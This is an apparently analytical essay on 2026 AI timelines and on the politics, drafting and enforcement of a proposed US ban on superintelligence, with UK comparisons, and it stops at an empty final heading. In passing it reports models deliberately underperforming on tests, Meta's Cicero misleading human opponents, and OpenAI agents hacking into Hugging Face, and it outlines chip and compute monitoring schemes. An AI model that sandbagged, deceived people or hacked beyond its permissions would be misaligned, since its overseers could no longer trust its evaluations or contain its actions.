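Forecasters shortened their timelines for advanced AI during 2026, most sharply in November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. The project's mid-year update gave only slightly earlier dates, but with more confidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all the authors expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down.

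Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027. The table compares the dates that British politicians and American practitioners gave with the latest ones from forecasters and Google DeepMind's founders. The figures for the forecasting group Sentinel come from Nextgov/FCW, those for Demis Hassabis from The Free Press Journal, and those for his co-founder Shane Legg from Digg.

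| Who | When | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Ranger, citing "most experts" | February 2026 | AGI | 2040–2045, if at all |
| Lord Leong, citing "some experts" | February 2026 | AI exceeds human capabilities | By 2030 |
| Security practitioners, median | April–July 2026 | AI far beyond humans in all domains | 2038 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
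| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and AGI requires less capability than superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has long been more worried than most. But METR was estimating current progress rather than making a forecast. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. The fastest forecasts have always relied on that feedback. The AI Futures Project published five days later, and its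 main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the two publications are probably not independent.

A cautious official could still doubt METR's estimate. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, but much research is harder to specify and check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. A member of Congress therefore could not verify the estimate independently and would have to trust METR.

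Treating superintelligence as safely distant no longer seems reasonable. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, a ban introduced in January 2027 would need to pass and take effect that year to be sure of preceding superintelligence. An official who gives the project's view only a one-in-five chance of being right should still put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 7% or more.

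### Did officials move too?

The White House moved from doubting AGI to talking about winning, but it kept resisting limits. In August 2025, Trump's chief AI adviser called AGI overhyped. In November 2026, the month of the shortest forecasts, Trump still opposed global rules. The administration did not become more open to a prohibition as its doubts faded, which suggests that doubt about timing was not the main obstacle.

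This argument has two weaknesses. Sacks and Trump are different people, and Trump may never have shared Sacks's doubts. An official can also have several reasons for refusing, each sufficient on its own, so losing one would not change the decision. Doubt may have been enough to keep the White House from considering a ban in 2025, even though rivalry with China was enough to do so in 2026.

Doubt may matter more in Congress, but it is harder to judge there because so few members have said when they expect superintelligence. Many of the security practitioners thought their colleagues underestimated the pace of AI, and one wrote that "they think they have time to act, react, and plan". Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) suggested a reason: most people experience AI as a cleverer search engine, while many of its builders fear it could destroy humanity. A legislator whose staff use AI to summarise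 letters could easily feel that superintelligence is far away without having examined a forecast.

The new forecasts could not have changed many minds in three weeks of November and December, with an outgoing Congress. If members haven't sponsored a ban because of doubts they haven't examined, the number of sponsors should rise in 2027 as the forecasts become better known. But Cruz was already frightened in September, and Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill that month without him.

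## Could a prohibition be defined and enforced?

People who fear superintelligence may still oppose banning it because they doubt that anyone could write a clear ban or enforce one. Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But he opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" was too broad and would guarantee that America fell behind. He also thought that the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure what an AI system can do, and that authoritarians could manipulate the rules.

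### Which humans, and which tasks?

The summary that Sanders and Casar released that day gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one to qualify. The first covers any system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

The word "match" extends the prohibition from superintelligence to AGI, a much lower threshold. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If it did qualify, OpenAI had just released a system that the bill would prohibit. But Brockman was promoting a product, and companies have no agreed test for AGI either.

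It is also unclear which humans the AI has to match. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper, which ranks AI on five levels.

| Level | General AI at this level performs at least as well as |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled adult |
| 2. Competent | The median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99% of skilled adults |
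| 5. Superhuman | Everyone |

Only level 5 is superintelligence in the usual sense. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Tarassenko put general AI at level 1 and expected the next generation of models to reach level 2. Companies have since released that generation. A court would therefore probably find a strong model on sale in late 2026 illegal if it compared the model with an ordinary skilled adult, but legal if it compared the model with the best specialist in every field.

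The text of 23 September seems to define superintelligence somewhat more strictly. Stan reported that a system must beat human performance in "most domains or tasks", and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) likewise described one that "exceeds" human ability, so matching humans would no longer be enough. But a regulator would need a list of domains to decide what counts as "most". Suppose it tests a model on 100 tasks and the model beats people on 60, nearly all of them in mathematics and programming. If the regulator instead grouped those tasks into two domains, the same model would fall far short of "most". A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, and some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments without anyone training them to.

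Other definitions are narrower. Sanders himself described superintelligence on X as "smarter than any human" and able to operate independently "beyond our control", which would exclude everything on sale today. S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI testing, defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A mistake under that bill would also matter less, because its definition determines what the government should assess, whereas Sanders and Casar use theirs to decide what is a crime.

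The phrase "easily be modified" raises a different problem, because developers routinely change what a finished model can do by training it further, connecting it to software tools or letting it work longer on each task. Without the clause, a company could build a superintelligence, disable one function and declare that it had complied. American gun law has a similar rule for weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and courts have had to decide how much skilled work "readily" allows. A gunsmith can test this by trying the conversion, but somebody may discover how to modify an AI model a year after thousands of people have downloaded it.

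The second definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It is based directly on the danger, and it would apply to a system that has a few very dangerous skills but is mediocre at everything else. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Evaluators can check whether a model can hack, persuade people or copy itself, but they then have to guess whether those abilities would be enough to disempower humanity. No model on sale in late 2026 plausibly meets this definition.

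British campaigners have tried to define the systems they want to restrict without comparing them to human intelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, shortly before the American bill appeared. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel's bill would restrict systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. A regulator using this definition wouldn't have to measure a system's intelligence, but the definition might also cover a good hacking tool. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support.

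### The precursor list

The American bill might cover today's models even if they don't count as superintelligence, because it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the bill lists six of these characteristics and defines them as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for use inside a single company.

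The table sets five of the six, as Reason and Roll Call described them, against what AI systems have already done.

| Trait | Existing evidence |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could not rule this out for a new model |
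| Deceiving humans | In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, misled human opponents |
| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite the software tools they use |

By the sponsors' own account, today's leading models already have at least two of the traits. Reason's main criticism is correct on this point, and a legislator who wants to ban only superintelligence has good reason not to cosponsor the bill as written. Read literally, the deception trait could even apply to a program that bluffs at poker.

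A prohibition still needs some rule about precursors, because if it applied only once a superintelligence existed, the regulator would be too late to do anything about it. Drafters could narrow the list by specifying the level of capability that is banned. For example, they could ban systems that can complete a major AI research project without human help but allow those that help a researcher find bugs.

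Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it might win Republican support. But when the host asked how it would work, he referred back to the September bill, which, as Reason points out, mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. The drafting would be hard because AI already helps with so much research, as METR found at Anthropic. The bill would interrupt ordinary work at the company if it were strict and change very little if it were loose.

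Vague wording is a bigger problem when a law carries criminal penalties. According to *Reason*, the proposed penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and a researcher who trains a model without knowing what it will be able to do might fit that description. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law because judges could not tell which crimes posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. A law covering traits that "could lead to" superintelligence could be challenged on the same grounds.

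Marcus would put the burden of proof on developers. He recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, under which narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier could continue. Developers could build anything more intelligent, general and autonomous only after they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control it. The regulator would not have to identify a superintelligence, because developers could not build a system if there were doubt about whether they could control it. Marcus liked this approach because it gives companies a standard to work towards, whereas only Congress could lift a permanent ban.

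Aguirre's wording is stricter than it may look. It would take effect at the current frontier, far below superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that no method exists to control systems smarter than humans. If he is right, nobody could yet meet the standard for those systems. For some years, a company might notice little difference between the two approaches.

### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

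On 29 September 2026, six days after the bill was unveiled, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that this did not change the legal definition of AI. The order would not change how a court read a ban either, because courts apply the definition Congress writes into a law.

The difficulty is political, because people use "superintelligence" to mean very different things. A government department that announces its support for "Super Intelligence" may mean software that sorts its post. A constituent who has heard the president use the word for all AI could easily think that Sanders wants to ban ChatGPT, and an opponent of his bill has no reason to correct them. The companies add to the confusion. According to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain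 Climate Backlash* (2026), Zuckerberg wants Meta to give billions of people a personal "superintelligence", by which he means an assistant for everyday life.

There is no good evidence that Trump chose the term to obstruct the bill. Its sponsors could avoid the problem by describing the forbidden abilities instead of using the term.

### Could anyone hide a superintelligence?

Speakers in the Lords debate had four minutes each, and Tarassenko did not explain why he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. In the same speech he asked the government to consider forcing companies to open their models for safety testing. The government could enforce that against companies it knows about, so his doubts may concern developers who hide or work abroad.

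Lord Markham, a Conservative, said that building nuclear weapons takes enriched uranium and the resources of a state, and that other countries can see it happening, yet North Korea still got them. He thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He therefore worried more about a one-sided moratorium than about Western development, because North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop superintelligence first.

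Markham underestimated what it takes to train a leading model today. The bill's pause would start at 10^25 computing operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 10^25 operations take about 290,000 days on one chip, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. Those chips would cost roughly $300 million and draw about as much electricity as a small town. Al-Qaeda could not do this, and North Korea might be able to, but not easily in secret.

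The main attraction of a threshold based on computing power is that developers and inspectors can apply it without deciding whether a model is as clever as a person. A developer can calculate how much computing power a model will use before training starts, and an inspector can calculate how much was used from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they ran.

The number measures computation, however, and developers keep needing less of it for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips a month to train today will take about 1,700 chips next year and 280 the year after. Markham's prediction would then be much closer to the truth. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or get better results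 from a finished model by giving it more time to work, and a limit on training covers neither method well.

A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction subjects more universities and small companies to regulation. Researchers need large computers to find out which ideas work at scale, so a pause would probably slow the improvement in algorithms too, though nobody knows by how much.

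The most detailed proposal for a lasting ban shows how far enforcement might have to go. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long campaigned against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about half a million dollars' worth) in registered facilities. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

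Lord Stevenson's objection applies directly to that last measure. He wanted AI regulated but opposed suppressing superintelligence because "inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in the human psyche". A ban limited to very large training runs would leave most inquiry alone. One that also covered algorithms would restrict what scientists may work on and publish, and such rules are hard to maintain. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

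### Chips and inspectors

Hardware is easier to control than ideas because few companies make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. A government that watches these companies can learn roughly how many chips exist and who bought them.

Chips can also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require some kind of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. He aimed to stop smuggling to China, but a prohibition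 could use the same system.

Existing controls on chips have failed to prevent large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. By the calculation above, that many H100s could complete fourteen training runs of 10^25 operations every month. Location checks would help more with new chips than with those already sold.

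Knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a small record of the model it was working on, and that the developer keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors could then check whether the records from a sample of chips matched the log. To hide a large run, a developer would have to falsify the records on many chips or obtain thousands of chips that nobody was tracking.

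*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is probably the best overview of what is feasible. They concluded that countries could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. Some rely on security features inside chips or separate devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a country would have to get past all six. But they were considering projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and they acknowledged that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

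Tarassenko's word "unenforceable" is therefore too strong for a ban that starts soon and covers very large projects. Inspectors could start with chip sales records, satellite images, electricity use and visits to data centres, and add the newer devices as they become ready. His view is much more plausible for a permanent ban, which would have to keep working after the number of chips needed has fallen to a few hundred.

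### Who would hold the power?

Some critics worry more about what would happen if a ban worked. Dean Ball, who had recently left the Trump White House after helping to write its AI plan, raised this concern after the Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025. He argued that nobody could show superintelligence to be safe without building it somewhere, so a ban lasting until scientists agreed it was safe would need an officially approved builder, probably controlled by governments. He thought such a monopoly could be more dangerous than competition between companies.

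His argument applies to the Statement better than to the Sanders-Casar bill, which has no condition for lifting the ban and so needs no approved builder. The argument could still apply if a government exempted itself. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government, so Congress would have to state clearly that a ban also covered the Pentagon.

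Enforcing a prohibition would create some dangerous power. An agency that can see what every large computer is doing could misuse what it learns, and Baker and colleagues warned that verification needs safeguards against abuse. But power could also become concentrated if superintelligence stays legal. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned the Lords that a small group who controlled superintelligence could make most people "politically powerless". For someone who distrusts monopolies, a company or government that owns a superintelligence seems considerably worse than a government with powers to inspect data centres.

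Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme" is also about who would be in charge. But a treaty does not need a world authority. President Reagan, who was not a globalist, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and under it the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans monitored one at Votkinsk in Russia.

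### What the precedents have in common

Lord Hunt's precedents were the 14-day limit on embryo research, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1980s nuclear treaty, presumably the one Reagan signed. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but only 46 signed it, and the last countries ratified it in 2009.

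| Precedent | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Military value | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Partly; inspectors visit declared plants, but small stocks are easy to hide | Low against well-protected troops | Small; companies kept their ordinary products |
| Intermediate-range nuclear missiles | Yes; inspectors and satellites could count them | High, but both sides kept other nuclear weapons | Very small |
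| 14-day embryo rule | With difficulty, though researchers need licences and want to publish | None | Small |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Yes, in samples of air | Low | Large, but companies could develop substitutes |
| Superintelligence | Large training runs, yes; better algorithms, no | Possibly decisive | Very large |

Each of these agreements had at least one big advantage that a ban on superintelligence would lack. Chemical weapons were not much use to the armies that gave them up, but Syria still used them after joining the convention. The missiles were valuable, but both sides could count them, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case commercially, because a large industry accepted it once substitutes seemed likely. Specialised AI might be a substitute for superintelligence if it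 can deliver most of the same benefits.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging comparison. It banned weapons that are easy to hide and potentially very powerful, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for almost two decades. A treaty on superintelligence that relied on promises could be violated in the same way, which is a stronger reason to include inspections than to have no treaty.

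The embryo rule is the only one of these precedents that was adopted before the technology it restricted existed. It wasn't seriously tested until 2016, when two teams grew embryos almost to the limit. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers stopped recommending an absolute ban on going further, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days. A ban on superintelligence would probably come under much heavier pressure once developers got close to building it, because far more money and military power would be at stake.

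## Are politicians afraid of seeming alarmist?

A legislator could believe that superintelligence is dangerous and a ban is workable, and still keep quiet for fear of sounding like a crank. Backing a ban publicly means telling voters that a computer program might kill them, an idea most people had until recently encountered only in films. The fullest evidence about this fear comes from Britain, where ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill, has been asking politicians since late 2024 to sign a warning about extinction.

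### What ControlAI heard in Parliament

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from asking ChatGPT for help with speeches or similar tasks. Few of their staff had time to read about it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop projects that were too risky. Others were defeatist, and asked how a country that could not get videos of suicides off the internet would manage superintelligence.

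These people doubted the danger, or that anyone could do much about it, but none sounded embarrassed. Embarrassment came up when ControlAI asked for signatures to a statement. The statement opens with the call by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Signatories also state that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI showed the statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

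Even people who work in Parliament overestimated how much the word would frighten their colleagues. One in three of the lawmakers briefed by May 2025 signed. By February 2026, ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. People who share this mistaken view of their colleagues can all stay silent for no good reason.

The wording also makes signing safer than it sounds. The sentence about extinction only reports what eminent people have said, so a signatory can point sceptical constituents to the Nobel laureates. García Martínez used the same method in meetings. She expected parliamentarians to ask how AI could cause extinction if she simply said that it could, so she handed them the list of scientists and chief executives who had said so. They would read down the names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates was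 there.

### The evaluation

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The count comes from an evaluation co-written by lgonza, a member of the Torchbearer Community, a network that works with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff helped found the network, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the evaluation. The evaluators disclosed these ties, but the ties make the evaluation more a sympathetic review than an independent one.

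By one calculation, 48.5% of politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign signed after a meeting. This rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. Andrea (2026), summarizing ControlAI's own impact report, gave the same figure as roughly one in two.

The evaluators compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, signed up 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI signed up parliamentarians about twice as fast, though its total includes members of the devolved legislatures. It recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union and signed up 87 MPs in about a year, against roughly 46 for ControlAI in 16 months. But a majority of the public already wanted that referendum, and Boris Johnson signed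 within ten days of the launch.

ControlAI's record is weak evidence about the average parliamentarian. People who accept a 45-minute briefing from a group that campaigns on extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. An advocate also wrote the account of the meetings, partly to encourage other advocates. Most importantly, the 125 signatories endorsed binding regulation. ControlAI now argues for a prohibition, and some of its supporters have called for one in Parliament, but the signatures can't all be counted as support for a ban.

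As a rough test, if politicians mainly feared voters, then peers, who never face an election, should sign more readily than MPs. MPs made up 42% of the 140 briefings (about 59) and peers 35% (about 49). Each house provided around 46 signatures, or 79 per 100 briefings for MPs and 95 for peers. The figure for devolved legislators, who do face elections, is about 104. These are not conversion rates, since some people signed without a briefing and the signatures date from three months later than the briefings. The gap between MPs and peers is in the expected direction but fairly small. Fear of ridicule from colleagues or the press would affect both houses, so this comparison would not detect it.

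### Ten legislators and one changed mind

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how a group can stay almost silent even when most of its members are close to speaking. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten legislators all worry about superintelligence. One will speak out regardless of what anyone else does, so her threshold is 0. Another needs one colleague to go first, another needs two, and so on up to a legislator who needs nine. Once the first legislator speaks, the one who needed one colleague speaks too, then the one who needed two, and so on until all ten have spoken.

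If the second legislator's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine stay the same, the first legislator speaks but nobody follows her, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The number of public warnings falls from ten to one, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A researcher who interviewed all ten legislators in private would hardly notice a difference between the two groups.

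| The ten legislators | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| Second threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| The same, but an outsider they all respect speaks too | 10 |
| Thresholds of 0 to 4, and five who are unconvinced and will never speak | 5 |

In the third row, the outsider raises the number of speakers from one to two. That is enough for both legislators who needed two speakers to join, and the rest then follow. ControlAI's list of Nobel laureates may have worked this way. Under this model, the number of silent legislators is also a very poor guide to how many of them are worried.

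García Martínez's account of the campaign partly resembles the model. The first supporters were the hardest to get, because they saw more risk in taking a stance and had no colleagues to point to. From about 10 supporters to about 40 or 50, growth was steady and depended on giving more briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange and the campaign spread faster. Dividing ControlAI's published totals by time gives a rough check.

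| Period | New signatories | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-May 2025 | about 23 | 4 |
| Mid-May to December 2025 | about 77 | 11 |
| December 2025 to early May 2026 | about 25 | 5 |

The figure of 23 is a third of the 70 people briefed and excludes anyone who signed without a briefing, so the real acceleration was probably a little smaller. Signing did speed up, but it later slowed. When García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", signatures were arriving at about half the previous year's pace. A threshold model can also produce that pattern, if the remaining politicians would sign only after far more than 125 others had. ControlAI may also have reached the most sympathetic politicians already, or shifted its attention from signatures to debates and amendments.

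Some of the support seems to have spread without ControlAI present. If the 48.5% rate applies to all of the 160 or so meetings, it accounts for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 came from people who signed without a meeting or before it started. The evaluators attributed only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Colleagues may have recruited many of the other signatories.

But a colleague's signature can persuade as well as reassure. An MP who thought the danger was nonsense may conclude that it is real after seeing a sensible friend sign. The growth in signatures would then look the same even though she was never a silent believer. García Martínez also named two outside causes, a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress, either of which could have made politicians more receptive in late 2025.

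### What members of Congress say over dinner

Evidence that fear keeps legislators quiet would have to show that they are more worried about superintelligence than they say in public. In the United States, such evidence comes mostly from campaigners. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A few months before the book was published, Soares reported in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that several members of Congress had praised it in private but none of them would endorse it in public.

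He also described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

Private praise is weak evidence of what officials think. García Martínez found that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing stupid, so she learned to trust actions such as signatures and introductions instead. Soares acknowledged that people sometimes tell him the officials are just saying what their supporters want to hear. The official's remarks at the dinner are harder to dismiss that way because they went well beyond what the guests had said, but they come from one campaigner's account of a single unnamed official.

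National-security professionals, who had less to lose, were more forthcoming. Of the seven whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five gave the book strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* lists several former officials among the endorsers, including Fiona Hill, once a senior director at the National Security Council. This fits the idea that holding office makes people careful. But a member of Congress could be seriously worried about AI and still find the book's title too strong to recommend it.

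At least one member has since done so. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a congressional hearing and told people to read it. He had been concerned about superintelligence since at least 2007, and for most of that time hardly anyone in Congress joined him, so he is a good example of a legislator with a threshold of 0.

Soares blames advocates more than politicians. He thinks campaigners who seem ashamed of their views teach officials to find them shameful. His example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the legislature weakened and the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had wanted its drafters to talk openly about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that even the weakened bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a new industry, because anyone who expected extinction would ask for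 more than annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted both explanations.

Few members of Congress had taken AGI seriously in public before September 2026, and those who had were no more likely to be on the left than the right. These findings come from a project, described in *What Washington Says About AGI*, that used AI models to collect and score every member's statements. The scores are rough, but they suggest that neither party had made the subject taboo.

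*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a low-key House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026 at which members of both parties raised fears about AI. Most talked about familiar problems, such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, said he recognised that AI was not going anywhere, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, though he wanted the government to pay for safety research.

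Asking a question let Crane raise the possibility of extinction without claiming to believe in it. Yassamin Ansari, the Arizona Democrat who after the midterms called for a superintelligence ban, was at the same roundtable. The concerns she raised there were AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy demand and its effects on the climate. She may have changed her mind in the following seven months, or felt freer to say what she already thought.

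### September 2026

In September, the warnings came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, backed him publicly, and Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Washington to "wake up" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*).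 Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), and senators could attend without committing themselves to anything.

President Trump tried to make it politically riskier to warn about AI. The "doomer" label that David Sacks favoured already made it easy to dismiss people who gave such warnings without answering their arguments. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), on 14 September Trump grouped their warnings with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and called them part of a "sick conspiracy". A Republican who talked about extinction now risked a quarrel with the president as well as ridicule. The risk for Democrats may have fallen, because disagreeing with Trump rarely hurts them with their own voters.

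More than a dozen Republicans still told the broadcaster MS NOW that week that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was "not a hoax". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana talked about "the Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which suggests he thought voters would punish complacency more than alarm.

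The warnings therefore probably did make it politically safer to talk about the danger. Politicians could quote Anthropic's own staff, as ControlAI's signatories could quote Nobel laureates, and with dozens speaking in the same week nobody had to go first. The speed of their response also suggests that some were already privately convinced, since few people can study a new subject and reach a considered view in three days. But politicians often respond to big news within hours whether or not they had an opinion beforehand, and Solender described members "frantically seeking answers", which doesn't sound like people who had been convinced for years.

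Raw Story named four Republican senators who disagreed with Trump or wanted regulation: Tillis, Kennedy, Cramer and Josh Hawley of Missouri. None of them was on the ballot in November, and Tillis was retiring, as one would expect if speaking out carried a risk. However, two thirds of senators are not on the ballot in any given election, so all four would be off it by chance about one time in five. Several House Republicans also disagreed with the president, even though every House seat was up for election.

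Most of these members asked for measures much milder than a prohibition. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Others wanted a select committee. Casar called on Congress to pass the superintelligence ban, but the bill still had no other known sponsor when its text came out two weeks after Coxon's post. Legislators may need the support of many more colleagues to sponsor a ban than to say that AI is frightening, or they may be frightened but think a ban is the wrong answer.

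### Afraid or unconvinced?

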